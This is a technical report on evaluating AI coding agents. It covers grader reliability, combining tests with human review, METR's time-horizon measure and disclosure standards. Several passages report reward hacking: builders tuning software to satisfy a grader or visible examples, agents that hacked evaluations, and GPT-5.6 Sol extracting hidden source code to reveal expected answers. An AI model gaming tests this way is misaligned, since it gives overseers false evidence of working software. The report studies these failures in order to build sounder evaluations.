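The same grader's approvals are much less reliable when the builder is weak. If 10% of all builds work, 35% of approved builds work, and if 80% of all builds work, 95% of approved builds do. The team can put the builder's actual success rate into the formula, so the labelled set doesn't need a realistic mix of working and broken builds.

The check needs enough broken builds to estimate the grader's false-pass rate precisely. If a grader passes 10 of 50 broken builds, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 11% to 33%. In the example, the share of approved builds that work could then be anywhere from 66% to 85%.

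### How often browser graders are right

*EvoWeb* (2026) tests agents that extend a web application over ten successive requests. A browser agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives each test full, half or no marks. Its marks exactly matched people's on 87.7% of the 300 test runs compared.

Raw agreement can flatter a grader. People gave full marks to 212 of the 300 runs, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters, corrects for this:

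κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two would agree 56.6% of the time if each kept its mix of marks but assigned them at random, so κ = (0.877 − 0.566) / (1 − 0.566) ≈ 0.72.

In the published counts, the grader gave full marks to 204 of the 212 runs that people considered fully working (96%) and to 17 of the other 88 (19%). Both rates are very close to those in the worked example.

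These rates apply to single tests. If the grader's errors are independent, a working application with ten tests has a 0.96^10, or about 66%, chance of passing all of them. An application that should fail one of the ten passes them all about 13% of the time, and one that should fail three almost never does. A browser grader that requires every test to pass will therefore reject many working applications, and most of the broken ones it accepts will have a single fault.

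*TeleGen* (2026) audits the browser grader used by WebGen-Bench. One person reviewed 30 passes and 30 failures without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with 28 of the passes and 26 of the failures. This sample shows how often each verdict is right, but it doesn't directly give the false-pass rate. Scaling the results up to all 493 passes and 154 failures gives an estimated false-pass rate of about 20%, again close to the example, but this rests on only two false passes.

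Both audits may be too favourable. EvoWeb's annotators mostly judged from the grader's screenshots and recorded actions, so both they and the grader could have missed a fault that didn't appear there. For 39 runs the screenshots weren't enough, and the annotators opened the application themselves. They agreed with the grader on only 38.5% of those runs, compared with 95% of the rest. The researchers also limited the grader to clicking and typing, so they excluded tests that required dragging, hovering or keyboard navigation. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it would grade a music program in which users drag clips along a timeline.

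For Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues had people carry out 1,401 test steps on 18 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benchmark's grader at the time, agreed with people on 86.4% of steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 86.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.7%. Pairs of people agreed on 88.6–93.6%, so these three graders agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other.

GPT-5.2 was one of the best builders in the same study, but as a grader it agreed with people on only 36.1% of steps, which is worse than tossing a coin. A model that builds software well can still grade it poorly. GPT-5.2 may have stopped testing early, since it cost about 9 cents per test, compared with $1.48 for Sonnet 4.6.

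All these graders followed tests that someone else had prepared. Kong and colleagues gave models only the original request and the finished application, so each model had to decide what to check. GPT-5.1 found the largest share of the known defects, 33%, but only about a quarter of the defects it reported were real. Part of the problem was that the models' checklists covered 60–66% of what people had checked. The models were especially likely to leave out rules the request didn't mention, such as not letting two people book the same meeting room for the same time. Newer models may do much better, but a grader that starts from a one-sentence prompt still has to work out what to check.

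### Adding a second grader

A team could require two graders to approve each build. In the worked example, if the second grader has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both graders would approve 36.1 of the 40 working builds (0.95² × 40) and 2.4 of the 60 broken ones (0.2² × 60). About 94% of approved builds would then work (36.1/38.5), but the team would reject almost 10% of working builds instead of 5%.

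If the two graders make identical errors, the figure stays at 76%. If the second grader catches half of the first grader's false passes, it rises to about 86%.

Accepting a build when either of two independent graders approves it raises the false-pass rate to 36%, and only 65% of approved builds work. Vals AI now has a second model review only the failures, which carries the same risk of letting more broken applications through.

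Models from one family may well share errors because their developers train them on much of the same data with similar methods. For example, they may misread the same kind of screenshot or apply the same standard for a finished calendar. If two of them also use the same instructions and browser tool, neither will find a fault that the instructions don't mention or the tool can't reach.

The agreement figures from Tran and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 made the same errors. If the human labels are right, each model was wrong on just under 14% of steps. If their errors were independent, they would agree about 76% of the time, but they agreed 87.8% of the time. This implies that both were wrong on about 7.5% of steps, which is more than half of each model's errors.

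The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gives about 7.7%, so in this sample a grader from another company was no more independent. Some of the shared errors are probably mistakes or ambiguities in the human labels, which make every model look wrong. The graders also used the same browser tool and test steps. A second grader that checks the software differently, such as by inspecting the database, might add more than a second model that clicks through the same screens.

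### Leniency, self-preference and wording

Graders aren't always lenient. In *EvoWeb*, the grader's marks averaged only 0.023 higher than people's on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer, at 0.05, on tests of whether a new feature worked with an earlier one. In *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce code from research papers, the model judge was stricter than people. In nearly all their disagreements, people accepted the code and the model rejected it, apparently because the code looked too different from the reference solution.

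Graders are usually more reliable when the question is narrower. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how agents learn from experience, three grader agents agreed with people on 95–97% of individual checklist items. *CheckerBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 specific criteria for each decision when judging programs that scan code for security flaws, and reports a κ of 0.85 between the model's verdicts and people's. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that models agreed well with people on whether an agent had read certain files, but struggled to judge from a long log whether it had followed its instructions.

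Repeating the same grading is a poor check of accuracy, because a grader that overlooks the same fault every time will still give consistent verdicts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which covers customer-service tasks, a model judge's verdicts matched its own earlier ones 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time.

Earlier research found that language models tend to prefer their own writing, so *EvoWeb* regraded the applications with models from three other companies and found no sign of self-preference. Sonnet 4.6's applications scored 0.028 above the average for eight builders when Sonnet 4.6 graded them, and 0.060 above it when GPT-5.6 Terra did. Perhaps a browser grader has little chance to recognise its own style because it mostly sees whether buttons work. A grader that reads the source code might behave differently.

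Switching the grader from Sonnet 4.6 to Qwen3.5 397B lowered the average score from 0.579 to 0.457 but barely changed the builders' ranking. Comparing scores from different graders therefore requires running both graders on the same builds.

The evidence on wording is less direct. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the critic's advantage among human raters varied with its instructions. The order of presentation can also matter, because models tend to favour whichever option comes first. *EvoWeb* therefore showed each pair in both orders when it had models choose the more realistic of two sets of requests. A team can test its own grader by rewording the criteria and grading the labelled builds again. If many verdicts change, the criteria are probably too vague.

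### When the builder optimises against the grader

A builder that receives a grader's feedback may satisfy the grader's criteria without doing the work. If the grader always adds the same appointment to a calendar, a builder could make that appointment work and leave the general feature broken. Builders in the AgentSWE experiments by Wang and colleagues similarly fitted their software to the visible examples.

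Persistence alone can produce a false pass. Suppose a builder never fixes a fault but makes other changes and resubmits, and the grader has a 20% chance of missing the fault each time. The chance of at least one approval in ten rounds is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

In practice, verdicts on successive versions aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, a build that passes on its tenth attempt deserves less trust than one that passes on its first.

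Training models against automatic scores could make the problem worse. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* warned that it might encourage models to exploit the scoring without becoming more useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that appeared to have completed long tasks but had hacked the evaluation or cheated in other ways.

One remedy is to withhold some test cases from the builder, so that code written only for the visible ones fails. This stops working once the builder sees the results, even in summary, because it can then revise the software until the withheld cases pass. For the final verdict, an evaluator can write new tests after the build is frozen. Those tests should cover only behaviour that the specification states or the reference program shows, or correct software will fail them.

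Neither remedy catches a fault that all the tests and graders miss, so people should also try out a random sample of approved builds. Once a builder has revised its work to satisfy the grader, a false-pass rate measured earlier may understate the current rate, because the remaining faults are the ones the grader tends to miss.

### Passing tests and being ready to merge

Persuasive explanations can't change the result of a hidden test, but the test covers only what its author thought of. An overall review also covers whether the code is clear, documented and safe to build on. METR has twice compared the two methods on changes to existing open-source projects.

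In the first study, from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the projects' developers 20 minutes to four hours. METR reports that 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests, but none of the 15 that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge into the project. METR excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got the main function wrong. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix these four, while the original tasks had taken 1.3 hours on average. Four is too few to conclude that test-passing code is never mergeable. Even if half of such changes were mergeable, a sample of four would include no mergeable ones one time in 16.

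METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a larger study, suggests that half is about right. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody told the maintainers which changes an AI had written.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points below their test scores. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because the code didn't fix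 the problem or broke something else.

METR also expressed the gap as a difference in time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write mergeable code. Human developers usually get to revise a change after review, but these agents didn't. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the study left out Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many users considered a clear improvement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

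The finding doesn't transfer directly to whole programs either. In METR's sample, the human-written fixes changed about 17 lines on average. A new program involves far more design decisions that a reviewer could object to, but it has no existing conventions to break. Standards also depend on the project. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion merges every change to a one-person project and deals with problems later.

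Human reviewers can be wrong too, so when they disagree with tests, either could be at fault. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the changes that their projects had accepted. In *LMR-BENCH*, tests were the most accurate way to judge code, followed by people and then the model judge.

### Combining tests, graders and people

The evidence supports using all three, roughly in this order:

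1. **Write tests for everything the specification fixes, and hide some from the builder.** Tests are cheap to repeat and give the same verdict each time. The hidden ones reveal whether the software works beyond the examples the builder could see.
2. **Give the grader agent what fixed tests can't reach.** It can find its way around an unfamiliar screen or judge whether an error message makes sense. Each question should be narrow, with a stated result to look for, because graders do better on these than on general verdicts.
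3. **Measure the grader on labelled builds that nobody used to tune it.** A team that adjusts the instructions until the grader gets a set of builds right learns little from its score on that set. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study from another field, required a κ of at least 0.70 on both a development set and a separate set. It also required that people reject no more than 15% of the judge's positive verdicts. Deciding on such limits in advance stops a team from lowering them to suit its preferred grader.
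4. **Have people try a random sample of approved builds.** This directly estimates how many approved builds work, including those revised to satisfy the grader. If 23 of 30 work, the estimate is 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 88%. A smaller sample of rejected builds shows whether the grader is too strict.
5. **Have people look separately at cases where the tests and the grader disagree, or where the grader's evidence is unclear.** These are the most likely places to find mistakes, as EvoWeb's 39 difficult runs suggest. The team should keep them out of the random sample, because they would make the grader look worse than it is.

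For a calendar app, the tests might check the dates of repeating events, while the grader creates an event through the app's interface and confirms it is still there after signing out and back in. A person might then use a few approved versions for a day and notice that a reminder arrives an hour late after the clocks change. The team can turn that fault into a new test and add the build to the labelled set. It should then measure the grader again on other builds.

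## Turning results into a measure of autonomous capability

A team with reliable tests and graders can measure how many of an agent's programs work. It may also want to know how big a job it can give the agent without supervision. That depends on how long the job would take a person, how often the agent succeeds, how much human help the agent needs, what it costs, and which kinds of work it can do.

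A single score doesn't measure how much an agent costs to run, how much human help it needs, or whether it can build other kinds of software. Suppose two agents each get 60% of a set of calendar apps right. One works alone and costs $5 per app, while the other costs $200 per app and needs a programmer to restart it twice a day. Their scores don't reflect these differences or show whether either agent could build an accounting system.

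### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon accounts for task length and, to some extent, reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

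METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

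p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how sharply the success rate falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. MirrorCode's 19-day run therefore doesn't imply a 19-day horizon.

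### Claude Opus 4.5 on an eight-hour task

Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, is a useful historical example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its time horizons on METR's original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which are enough to draw the curve.

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Taking logarithms of the odds at 27 minutes gives

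ln 4 = b × log₂(289 / 27)

1.386 = b × 3.42

b ≈ 0.405.

An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, so

p(480) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.405 × log₂(480 / 289))) = 1 / (1 + e^0.297) ≈ 0.43.

The curve therefore gives Opus 4.5 about a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.405), or about two thirds.

The 43% is an average over different tasks. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent given one eight-hour job may therefore be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail.

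The estimate is also imprecise. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for the 289-minute horizon. With the same slope, the chance of success on the eight-hour task would be 30% at the low end of that interval and 64% at the high end.

Eight hours was near the top of the original suite's range of task lengths, with only 14 tasks that long or longer. The same formula gives 22% for a 40-hour task, but the suite had no tasks of that length to check it against. The calculation assumes that the odds keep falling by a third each time task length doubles, but a week-long project may contain difficulties that shorter tasks don't.

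Extending the curve the other way gives an equally doubtful result, a 99% horizon of about seven seconds for Opus 4.5. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Someone who needs software that nearly always works can't get that assurance from a 50% horizon.

### How good is human time as a yardstick?

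To fit its curve, METR also assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

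The 27-minute figure in the example lies within the flat stretch, so a slightly different success rate would change the 80% horizon a lot. The slope from that calculation may also be too gentle for longer tasks, so the true success rate on eight-hour tasks could be somewhat below 43%.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, and for some tasks it relies on expert estimates or times from quality checks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so METR's figures are better evidence of how fast models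 are improving than of how many hours of work a model can do.

A time horizon also depends on whose hours it is based on. METR's professionals are new to each task, like a freelance contractor on the first day. A programmer who has maintained a calendar app for years might fix a problem in 20 minutes that would take the contractor three hours, so a three-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent can do three hours of that programmer's work.

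### Models that outgrow the tasks

To locate a model's time horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but only five of the 31 have measured human times. On this suite, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes. METR tested Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

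In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that this ceiling exists only because METR uses a 50% success threshold, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He's right about 80%, since Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos, well within the range of METR's tasks. But a 95% horizon would have the same problems as a 99% one.

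Cheating caused a different problem in June. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its ReAct harness, a simple loop of reasoning and tool use. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
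|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the estimates robust, whichever way cheating attempts are scored. Counting every attempt as a failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer instead of doing the work. Leaving them out removes several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

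*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November, and uses a new suite with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is second-hand, and estimates near the top of METR's earlier suite had very wide confidence intervals.

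Models did worse on the more open-ended tasks in the update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks resemble a one-sentence software request more than tasks with fixed answers do, because someone has to judge whether the result was worth making.

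### Horizons inside an AI company

Results from ordinary work give another way to check the horizon. OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human intervention, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for March and October 2026. The formula above can turn them into rough horizons if the two groups of tasks take typical times of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale:

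| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% figures are extrapolated a long way from only two points per curve, but Naam also finds slow progress at 80%. After adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, he puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes and Google's at about nine. He calculates that a forecast in the style of METR's chart would give horizons 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

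Part of that gap comes from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Naam mentions an earlier estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers behind METR's times. OpenAI presumably estimates times for its own researchers, who know the code. Dividing METR's 40-hour week by ten gives four hours, which isn't far from 2.2. But even this correction, the largest available, wouldn't close the gap at 80%.

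Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already found similar growth in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

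Even the newest models fall short on some everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Weeks of human work for $251

MirrorCode seems to support much longer horizons. Rein and the other developers believe that an engineer without AI would need 2–17 weeks to rebuild gotree, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251.

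The range is the developers' estimate of how long an engineer would need. Timing several engineers would be more convincing, but at $150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere, each attempt would cost $12,000 to $102,000. Some engineers might also give up before finishing.

The range is wide for good reasons. An engineer who already works with evolutionary trees would start well ahead of one who has to learn what each command is for. An exact copy also has to reproduce rare cases, and it's hard to predict how long the last few will take. Engineers seldom rebuild a whole program from its behaviour, so there is little experience to base an estimate on. The upper end is 8.5 times the lower end, or about three doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that uncertainty alone corresponds to about 11 months of AI progress.

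Even a precise estimate of how long gotree would take a human wouldn't show that Opus 4.7 has a time horizon of several weeks. Measuring a time horizon requires success rates on many tasks with known human completion times, and gotree is only one program. The evidence supports little more than Rein's claim that AI can do some coding tasks that take humans weeks.

Rebuilding gotree also differs from most work that takes a programmer weeks. On a new calendar product, a programmer might spend much of the time finding out what customers want, agreeing on a design and waiting for other teams. With gotree, the agent can consult the original program to settle any question about what the software should do, and it can run about two thirds of the tests at any time.

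METR's own tasks have some of the same limitations. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways they differ from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents and few limits on resources. These differences are a good reason not to equate a model's time horizon with hours of someone's job. Witkin goes further and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since the same tests have measured a large improvement in models over several years.

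METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they contain many separate parts. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Gotree's parts are less separate, because its 40-odd commands work on the same kind of data and presumably share much of their code. Still, an agent can work on one command at a time, and the visible tests show which ones are finished. The weeks of human effort the project demands are probably due more to its size than to any part that needs weeks of connected thought.

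### Whose capability is it?

All these results measure a model together with its harness. METR chooses a harness for each model by testing on a small set of practice tasks, and checks afterwards that the model had enough tokens. In January it compared two sets of evaluation software, Vivaria and Inspect, on the same original tasks. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect changed Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon from 289 to 270 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. These differences were small compared with the confidence intervals, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria.

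Adding a grader can be a much bigger change. Factory's three roles raised scores considerably on hard ProgramBench tasks, but used 14 times as many credits on gdal. The higher score is a fair measure of what that system can do for that money, but not of what the model can do alone. A rival model in a basic harness may look worse only because it had no grader.

Whether to include the grader depends on what the measure is for. A company choosing a coding tool should test the harness it will actually use. Someone assessing the risks of a new model wants to know what a determined user could get out of it, and a test in a basic harness may understate that. A comparison between models should give each model the same harness and budget, with a second set of results in each model's best harness if there's money for it.

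Where the grader came from also affects what a result measures. If the grader runs on a different model from the one writing the code, the result reflects both models. If an engineer had to tune the grader's instructions, as Rajasekaran did, the result partly reflects the engineer's skill. The tuning is still useful if the same instructions work on the next hundred projects, but a result on the project used to tune them isn't autonomous.

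Cost can change which system looks better. Suppose a single agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while a version with a grader costs $60 and succeeds 75% of the time. Dividing cost by success rate gives $50 per working program for the first and $80 for the second. But someone has to find out which programs work. If that takes $20 of a tester's time per attempt, the figures become

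(10 + 20) / 0.20 = $150

(60 + 20) / 0.75 ≈ $107.

The version with the grader is now cheaper.

METR has also proposed a measure based on cost, the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons ranging from $0 to $3,300.

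On gotree, by contrast, the agent cost at most about a fiftieth of the estimated human price. The speedrun had already gone through many rounds of improvement, so an agent had to find ideas that its contributors had missed. An agent that is very cheap for copying a program can evidently be poor value for improving one, although the human costs are uncertain and newer models may do better.

### What to publish with a result

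Since no single number covers all this, people who publish a result should give enough detail for others to judge it. There are already standards for some evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions STREAM, which covers what companies should disclose about evaluations and currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons, and AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. For software built by coding agents, the template below would cover the main points. The last column applies it to Carlini's C compiler, one of the better-documented projects:

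| Item | What to state | Carlini's C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full request and everything in the agent's environment, including tests and reference programs | A GCC-compatible compiler that can build Linux, with extensive tests and GCC for comparison |
| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting and date, for every role | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Harness | Tools, roles, graders, stopping rules and limits | 16 agents in Claude Code, restarted in a loop |
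| Human interventions | Every change after the start, including changes to tests, prompts and graders | No active intervention in the coding, but Carlini improved the tests and feedback |
| Attempts | All runs, including failed and abandoned ones | Earlier models tried, number of Opus 4.6 runs not stated |
| Cost | Money, running time and people's time, with graders and failed runs included | Just under $20,000 over two weeks, Carlini's time not priced |
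| Pass rule | Who wrote the tests, what the agent saw, full passes and pass fraction | Boots Linux on three processor families, with GCC's help on x86, and passes 99% of most test suites |
| Overlap checks | Internet access, comparison with existing code, and signs of memorisation | No internet access, but GCC and LLVM were almost certainly in the training data |

Human interventions are the easiest item to understate. A log of when and why each one occurred would let readers decide which ones matter. The pass rule should also state how the evaluator scored cheating, since that choice alone changed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon from 11 hours to over 270 hours.

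Anyone who adds a human-time estimate should give its range, explain how they arrived at it, and say whether it refers to a newcomer or someone who knows the project. A useful claim might then read: "In December 2026, this model in this harness tried to build 20 calendar apps, with one attempt at each and no human help after the prompt. Fourteen passed every hidden test, and the average cost was $40. Two programmers new to the project took 25 and 60 hours to build one of the apps."
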